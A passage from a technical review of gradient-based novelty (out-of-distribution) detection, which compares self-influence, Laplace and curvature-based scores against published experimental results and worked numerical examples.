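The replies help novelty detection more than the original use, since a detector does not need to predict the result of retraining, but it does need scores that do not depend on the random seed. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, tested this for self-influence by training language models twice with different starting parameters, batch sizes and data orders. The two rankings of the training examples by self-influence had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 to 0.95 for a question-answering model and 0.73 to 0.90 for a translation model. For influence between different examples, an earlier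 study found correlations below 0.07.

The most self-influential tenth of the examples overlapped by 78–88% in the first model but only 41–65% in the second, and a detector depends on this end of the ranking. Changing the network's size or type of attention made the rankings less stable. Bejan and colleagues tested only training examples, so we are still assuming that scores for unseen inputs are stable. They also list wrong labels, ambiguity, difficulty and novelty among the causes of high self-influence.

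### Scores driven by gradient length

Self-influence may be stable partly because it follows the size of the loss, which tends to be similar across training runs. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) reports that loss and gradient length are generally very closely related. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, adds that gradient lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set, so a few long gradients dominate the rankings. *TAKE* (2026) finds the same bias in scores from a single checkpoint, which overemphasise noisy or difficult examples, and corrects it by combining gradients from throughout training.

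In diffusion models, the gradient's length can be an artefact of the method. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, found that it depends heavily on the denoising step used to compute it. They took 500 training images with almost no influence on a test image and recomputed their influence at the step that gave the longest gradient. The images rose by an average of 4,287 places in a ranking of 10,000.

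*DIPBox* (2026) takes the opposite view and uses gradient length as a substitute for self-influence that is easier to compute. It justifies this with the bound K(z, z) ≤ ‖g(z)‖²/μ, where μ is the smallest curvature. The bound shows that a short gradient has a small self-influence, but a long gradient can have a small one too. Self-influence uses curvature to account for the gradient's direction, so with Laplace weights of 1/100 and 1, a gradient of length 3 can have a self-influence anywhere from 0.09 to 9.

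The common remedy is to divide each gradient by its length before computing influence, whereas the correlation that Lyons Keenan and colleagues use divides by the length after weighting by the inverse curvature. In the two-parameter example, dividing by plain length gives the gradient (30, 3) an influence of 0.00995 on the familiar example, almost the same as the familiar example's influence of 0.01 on itself. Its correlation with the familiar example is 0.71, compared with 1 for the familiar example with itself. The correlation is lower because the small part of the gradient in the free direction has little effect on the plain length but a large effect on the weighted length.

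Like GradPCA's cosine, a score that ignores gradient length can miss predictions that could be far off. According to the survey, gradient length does matter in training, even though existing estimators overemphasise it. A direct comparison would be easy with the loss series that Lyons Keenan and colleagues already record, because the variance of an input's own series estimates its self-influence, but they report no detection results for that variance alone.

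## Whether a high score means epistemic uncertainty, and whether that means novelty

Flagging an input as novel because its gradient score is high relies on three claims: that the score tracks the variance of the prediction under the posterior over parameters, that this variance is large where training data are missing, and that the inputs for which data are missing are the ones that come from a different source. Each claim can fail on its own, and a good AUROC on a benchmark does not show that all three hold.

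### From the score to the posterior variance

The gradient scores approximate the exact posterior in four steps, and the errors do not all point the same way.

| Step | What it leaves out | Effect on the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Expand around one trained solution | Other solutions that fit equally well | Usually too small |
| Linearise the network in its parameters | Changes beyond first order | Either way, and worst in free directions |
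| Replace the Hessian with the GGN | Second derivatives of the outputs, weighted by the prediction errors | Either way, but small after a good fit |
| Keep k eigenvectors | Every constraint outside those k directions | Too large if the other directions get the prior variance, too small if they get none |

The largest errors can come from the first step, treating the score as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Take a model with one parameter, f(x, θ) = θ(θ + x), and 100 training examples at x = 0 with target 1 and noise of variance 1. The output at x = 0 is θ², so θ = 1 and θ = −1 fit equally well. At x = 1 they predict 2 and 0. The posterior gives each solution half its weight, so the prediction at x = 1 has a standard deviation of about 1. A Laplace approximation centred on θ = 1 with α = 1 has a GGN of 400 and an output gradient of 3, so its standard deviation is only 3/√401, or 0.15.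 The local ensemble score is zero, because the model's only parameter direction has high curvature. Madras and colleagues found correlations of 0.50 to 0.87 with separately trained networks, which is consistent with the score being a useful but incomplete estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Linearising does the most harm in the free directions, which matter most for the score. The Laplace posterior gives each of these directions the full prior variance 1/α, which allows parameter changes much larger than the trained weights unless α is large. A first-order expansion is a poor guide to the original network's output after such a change.

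Replacing the Hessian with the GGN seems harmless by comparison, though the evidence is weak. Miani and colleagues ran local ensembles with both matrices on five networks, and the two versions' AUROCs stayed within 3 points of each other at the smaller memory budget. But both versions subtracted only three eigenvectors, so their results could hardly have differed much.

### What the variance depends on besides the data

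D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that even if one could avoid all four steps and compute the posterior exactly, its variance would have no built-in connection to novelty. They start with a thought experiment in which a model can be only one of two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out h, no uncertainty remains, even at inputs far from every training example. Uncertainty away from the data exists only if the prior allows many functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere.

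To test real priors without approximation, they used Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances that come from a kernel k(x, x′). A Bayesian network with infinitely wide layers and a suitable prior becomes one, and regression with it has an exact solution. The variance at x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − Σₙ βₙ(x) k(x, xₙ),

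where the coefficients βₙ(x) depend on the training inputs and on x.

With the squared exponential (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²), this variance does measure novelty. The first term is the same for every input, and the second is close to zero unless x lies near a training input. With l = 1 and a single noise-free training point, the variance is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. D'Angelo and Henning loosely describe this variance as a constant minus an estimate of the data's density.

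This argument fails for a ReLU network because the first term grows with the length of the input and the kernel does not measure distance. On a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of training points, the ReLU kernel's uncertainty did not follow the clusters, although the predictions were good. On a second problem, with training points on two concentric rings, uncertainty should have been high in the centre and in the gap between the rings, but it was not for ReLU networks. Networks with cosine activations, whose kernel is close to the RBF kernel, behaved much better. D'Angelo and Henning repeated the first problem with networks of ordinary width, using a slow sampling method that approximates the posterior closely, and found the same patterns.

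The linearised Laplace variance has the same form and the same problem, because its first term, the squared gradient length divided by α, varies from input to input. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a bias on its single output, an input that activates no hidden unit has a derivative of 1 for that bias and 0 for every other parameter. Its prior variance is therefore 1/α, the lowest any input can have, before the calculation uses any training examples.

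Uncertainty away from the data depends on the prior over the weights as well as the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning fitted one network to the same one-dimensional data with two priors, one of which shrinks the variance of each weight as the layer gets wider. Both fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainties away from it. An operator cannot use the data to choose between them, because they differ only where there are no data.

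These experiments are limited as evidence about gradient scores because the kernel of an infinitely wide Bayesian network is fixed before training, whereas the gradients of a trained network reflect features learned from the data. Learned features may measure similarity better than pixel distance does, which could help gradient scores. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair, RBF-type kernels, which depend on pixel distance, classified best but did not stand out at detecting novel images. A small length scale l made ordinary test digits look novel, and a large one made novel images look familiar. No value in between avoided both errors, because some novel images were closer to the training images than some test digits were.

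With an infinitely wide ReLU network on the same task, the most uncertain familiar test image had a much higher variance than the least uncertain picture of clothing. This compares two extremes, so it shows only that no threshold separates the groups perfectly. It is more telling that when D'Angelo and Henning searched two-dimensional slices of image space for the points of lowest uncertainty, the points they found barely looked like digits.

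### New inputs with settled predictions

More data can determine the prediction for an input without including any similar inputs. If the data follow a periodic pattern and the prior allows only periodic functions, observations from a few cycles determine the function everywhere. D'Angelo and Henning compared such a prior with the RBF kernel on periodic data. The periodic prior had about half the error on held-out data (0.014 against 0.029) and a higher marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the prior and model assign to the training data. But its uncertainty was low even far from the training inputs. That low uncertainty is correct, although the inputs are novel. Choosing α by marginal likelihood, as is common, can therefore favour the prior that is worse at flagging novelty.

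A classifier can miss novel inputs when its task does not require the features that distinguish them from familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports on a ResNet-18 that learned to separate airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. That task does not require telling cats from dogs, and the last-layer features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7. The same overlap affects any score that depends only on last-layer features, including GradOrth, default GradPCA and last-layer Laplace. Gradients for earlier layers might still separate dogs from cats, since earlier activations keep more of the image, but the paper does not test them.

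The opposite error can occur when a rare input comes from a familiar source but the training data don't determine its prediction well. Suppose a source produces the input (1, 1) 49% of the time, (2, 2) 49% of the time and (3, 2) 2% of the time, and a linear regression is trained on 50 draws. There is a 36% chance that (3, 2) never appears in the training set. If it doesn't, the data constrain only the sum of the two weights, and without a prior the variance of the prediction at (3, 2) is unlimited. A detector that flags a later (3, 2) correctly identifies epistemic uncertainty, but the input isn't novel, because it comes from the same source as the training data.

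How one counts that error depends on what "novel" means. D'Angelo and Henning point out that there is no agreed mathematical definition. They call an input OOD if it is unlikely under the training distribution or outside its support. By the first criterion, a rare enough (3, 2) would count as novel after all. Benchmarks label inputs by the dataset they come from, which avoids the question.

### A digit classifier that scores clothing as familiar

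The most awkward results come from the smallest network Miani and colleagues tested, which has one hidden layer of 20 tanh units and classifies MNIST digits with 95% accuracy. All the scores that use leading eigenvectors ranked most pictures of clothing as more familiar than digits. The table gives AUROC in percent and the memory budget as a multiple of the number of parameters, P.

| Score | Budget | Rank or size | Clothing | Japanese characters | Rotated digits |
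|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ensembles | 3P | 3 | 27 | 30 | 49 |
| Local ensembles | 10P | 10 | 27 | 34 | 52 |
| SCOD | 3P | 3 | 27 | 31 | 51 |
| SCOD | 10P | 10 | 27 | 36 | 54 |
| Sketched Lanczos | 3P | 45 | 26 | 42 | 59 |
| Sketched Lanczos | 10P | 150 | 28 | 46 | 61 |
| Diagonal Laplace | P | – | 94 | 98 | 73 |
| Deep ensemble | 3P | 3 networks | 94 | 96 | 71 |
| Deep ensemble | 10P | 10 networks | 90 | 100 | 79 |

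The low rank is a likely cause of these low AUROCs, but it may not be the only one. Raising the rank from 3 to 150 increases the AUROC from 30 to 46 for Japanese characters, but only from 27 to 28 for clothing. However, 150 directions are less than 1% of this network's 15,910, so the experiment covers only the lowest end of the range.

A second comparison suggests that the score measures something other than familiarity. Another of the networks, a LeNet, was trained on clothing, with digits as the novel inputs. Local ensembles had an AUROC of 80 there at rank 3, meaning that a random digit outscored a random piece of clothing 80% of the time. In the network trained on digits, a random digit also outscored a random piece of clothing, 73% of the time. The networks differ in design, so this is not a controlled comparison, but if the score responded to the training data, the order should reverse.

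Rank-3 scores are close to the squared gradient length, so the likely cause is that digits have longer gradients than clothing in both networks. The tanh units may be the reason. In the digit network, 99% of the parameters are in the first layer, and the weights into a hidden unit contribute to the squared gradient length in proportion to ‖x‖²(1 − h²)², where h is the unit's output. If an image gives a unit a total input of 2, ignoring the bias, then doubling the brightness of every pixel raises ‖x‖² fourfold but pushes the total input to 4, where tanh is nearly flat and (1 − h²)² is about 2,800 times smaller. The contribution therefore shrinks by a factor of about 700. Pictures of clothing have many more bright pixels than digits, so they may well saturate more units and produce shorter gradients. Miani and colleagues do not report gradient lengths, so this is a guess.

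Diagonal Laplace may avoid the problem because it has a separate number for each weight. Some pixels near the edge of the frame are black in every training digit. The weights from those pixels have zero curvature and keep the full prior variance, while the weights from central pixels have much less. Images of clothing have bright pixels near the edge, so they get a high variance. A low-rank score can capture this only by keeping up to 20 directions for every pixel that digits regularly use, or thousands in total. The low rank may therefore be the cause after all, but an increase from 3 to 150 is too small to show it. The full curvature matrix of this network has 253 million entries, about a gigabyte at 32-bit precision, so a full-rank run would settle the question with little compute.

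Diagonal Laplace is still not a good detector in general. It did far worse than Sketched Lanczos on the clothing network and was close to chance on the CIFAR-10 network, where deep ensembles of three and ten networks both fell below chance on house numbers. Disagreement among trained networks, the usual reference for epistemic uncertainty, can therefore also be lower on novel inputs than on familiar ones.

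### Laplace without any curvature

*Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that discarding the curvature from the posterior slightly improves detection. The method, ICLA, treats only the last layer as uncertain and replaces its posterior precision H + λI with λI, where H is the curvature and λ is the prior precision. Every logit then has variance ‖h‖²/λ, where h is the feature vector, so the training data influence the score only through the trained weights and the choice of λ. If the posterior variance detected novelty because it reflects which parameters the data constrain, discarding the curvature should have made detection much worse.

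When the features are long compared with λ, correcting the probabilities for this variance divides all the logits by a number nearly proportional to the feature length, so the corrected confidence depends mainly on the direction of the feature vector. That confidence may well be a useful signal, but it has nothing to do with a lack of data.

The experiments used ResNet-18 networks and the OpenOOD benchmark, with three training runs each. The table gives average AUROC for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and for last-layer Laplace with the GGN, the empirical Fisher matrix, Kronecker factors (KFAC) or the identity.

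| Familiar data | Novel data | GGN | Empirical Fisher | KFAC | Identity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.94 | 89.54 | 88.02 | 90.01 | 88.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 91.54 | 92.09 | 90.73 | 92.50 | 90.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 81.44 | 81.66 | 80.30 | 81.45 | 80.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 80.00 | 80.17 | 77.77 | 80.79 | 77.76 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 81.84 | 81.86 | 81.73 | 81.88 | 83.34 |
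| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 89.39 | 89.45 | 88.94 | 89.45 | 90.13 |

The paper claims a significant improvement, with ICLA winning five of the six comparisons. But against the best of the three standard matrices, it wins four by 0.02 to 0.62 points, ties one and loses one. These margins are about as large as the spread between training runs. The last column shows that KFAC Laplace never differs from plain confidence by more than 0.03 points on the two CIFAR datasets, and that all four Laplace versions do worse than plain confidence on ImageNet.

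On CIFAR-10, the choice of λ affects the AUROC almost as much as the choice of matrix, which changes it by up to 2 points. With identity curvature, lowering λ from 7 to 1 raised the AUROC from 88.84 to 90.31 for near-OOD images and from 90.86 to 92.20 for far-OOD images. Maximising the marginal likelihood gave λ = 2.76, which was not the best value for detection. A variant called ICLA-zero, which leaves out the curvature even when choosing λ, scored higher still, at 90.56 for near-OOD and 93.18 for far-OOD images. With zero curvature, the marginal likelihood given by the standard formula keeps rising as λ falls towards zero, so the chosen value must depend on where the optimiser starts and stops.

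The paper attributes ICLA's advantage over standard Laplace to class separation. It argues that when a network's classes lie far apart in feature space, the Fisher matrix has a few very large eigenvalues and many very small ones, and so describes the features badly. To test this, the experimenters trained a network on five dissimilar CIFAR-100 classes, such as flowers and insects, and then replaced them one at a time with kinds of tree. As the classes became more alike, ICLA's advantage shrank, and standard Laplace eventually overtook it. Changing how the network trains had a larger effect than the choice of matrix. Sharpness-aware training, which looks for parameters in a flat region of the loss, brought standard Laplace on CIFAR-10 to 91.92 and 93.88.

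Detectors in feature space show a similar result. The Mahalanobis detector weights feature directions by an inverse covariance, much as last-layer Laplace weights them by an inverse curvature. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that, for a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, moving the covariance towards the identity matrix steadily improved detection, even though the resulting model fitted the familiar features worse.

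In the last layer of an image classifier, the Fisher matrix does little for detection, so the success of last-layer Laplace is not evidence that the method measures missing data. This finding does not apply to whole networks, where the curvature can separate parameters that affect the outputs on the training data from parameters that do not. On the digit classifier, using a diagonal curvature made a difference of 67 points.

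### The wrong-question argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, presented at ICML 2025, argues that such failures reflect a general problem. A classifier's features can show whether an input is represented unusually, and its outputs can show whether the label is in doubt, but detection requires knowing whether the input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds of that are proportional to p(x | OOD) / p(x), and there is no reason to expect a network trained only to separate familiar classes to contain this ratio. The paper calls the whole approach misspecified, with no easy fix.

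Its evidence covers false alarms on ordinary images and missed detections of novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the network's predictions are rightly uncertain. Detectors based on the network's outputs separated these ordinary images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of similar images from new classes, with an AUROC of only about 60. Scores that contain the variance of the predicted label, such as SCOD's, are vulnerable to the same error. On novel images of striped textures, the output-based detectors did no better than chance. Across 14 networks, such detectors accepted on average more than 60% of the OOD images as in-distribution at the usual threshold.

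The experimenters trained a linear classifier on both familiar and novel images to find out how much better a detector could do with the same features. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet images, this oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect. The paper calls this error irreducible, but a nonlinear detector could do better than a linear oracle, and a detector that uses earlier layers could do better than any oracle on the last layer.

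Using the novel images to choose 32 to 256 principal components raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the 32 components that were best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on plants and animals. Any method that fixes its subspace in advance, by a 97% threshold or a number of eigenvectors, makes this choice without information about the novel inputs, even though the best subspace depends on them.

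The argument against equating novelty with epistemic uncertainty is that with unlimited training data, the posterior collapses onto one parameter setting and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, yet novel inputs still exist. The paper illustrates this with a last-layer Laplace approximation on ResNet-18 features of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection got worse, approaching the performance of the network without any Bayesian treatment.

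This is correct for the last layer but not for every model. D'Angelo and Henning note that a model accepts many more inputs than the data source produces, and that its uncertainty about those inputs may remain even with unlimited data. They doubt that such uncertainty should be called epistemic, since no data from the task could reduce it. The two-point regression, with training inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2), shows how this happens. With α = 0.1, repeating the training set a thousand times lowers the variance at (5, 5) from 4.95 to 0.005, but the variance at (3, 1) only falls from 20.8 to 20.0. The repeated data still don't constrain the direction (1, −1), so the score detects that direction more cleanly. The collapse in the ResNet-18 experiment requires a layer small enough for the data to constrain every direction. Whole networks with millions of parameters may keep many unconstrained directions,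 though the experiment with dogs and cats suggests that a given novel input need not involve them.

Defenders of the existing scores can also object that the alternative requires computing p(x | OOD), which means guessing which novel inputs will arrive, and an operator doesn't know this. The paper's own test of the direct approach supports the objection. It trained a network on keyboards, porcupines and a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. The network put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a network to be unsure about a broad set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the familiar classes.

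That drawback matters because an operator often needs to know whether the network's answer is reliable, not whether the input is novel. The paper gives the example of medical images from a different hospital, which are out-of-distribution by any definition but which a good model should still classify. The posterior variance is better suited to judging reliability than to detecting novelty, since it can stay low wherever the training data determine the answer. Sharma and colleagues' second aircraft test, which counted an input as novel only if the network's error was large, is one of the few experiments that score detectors on reliability.
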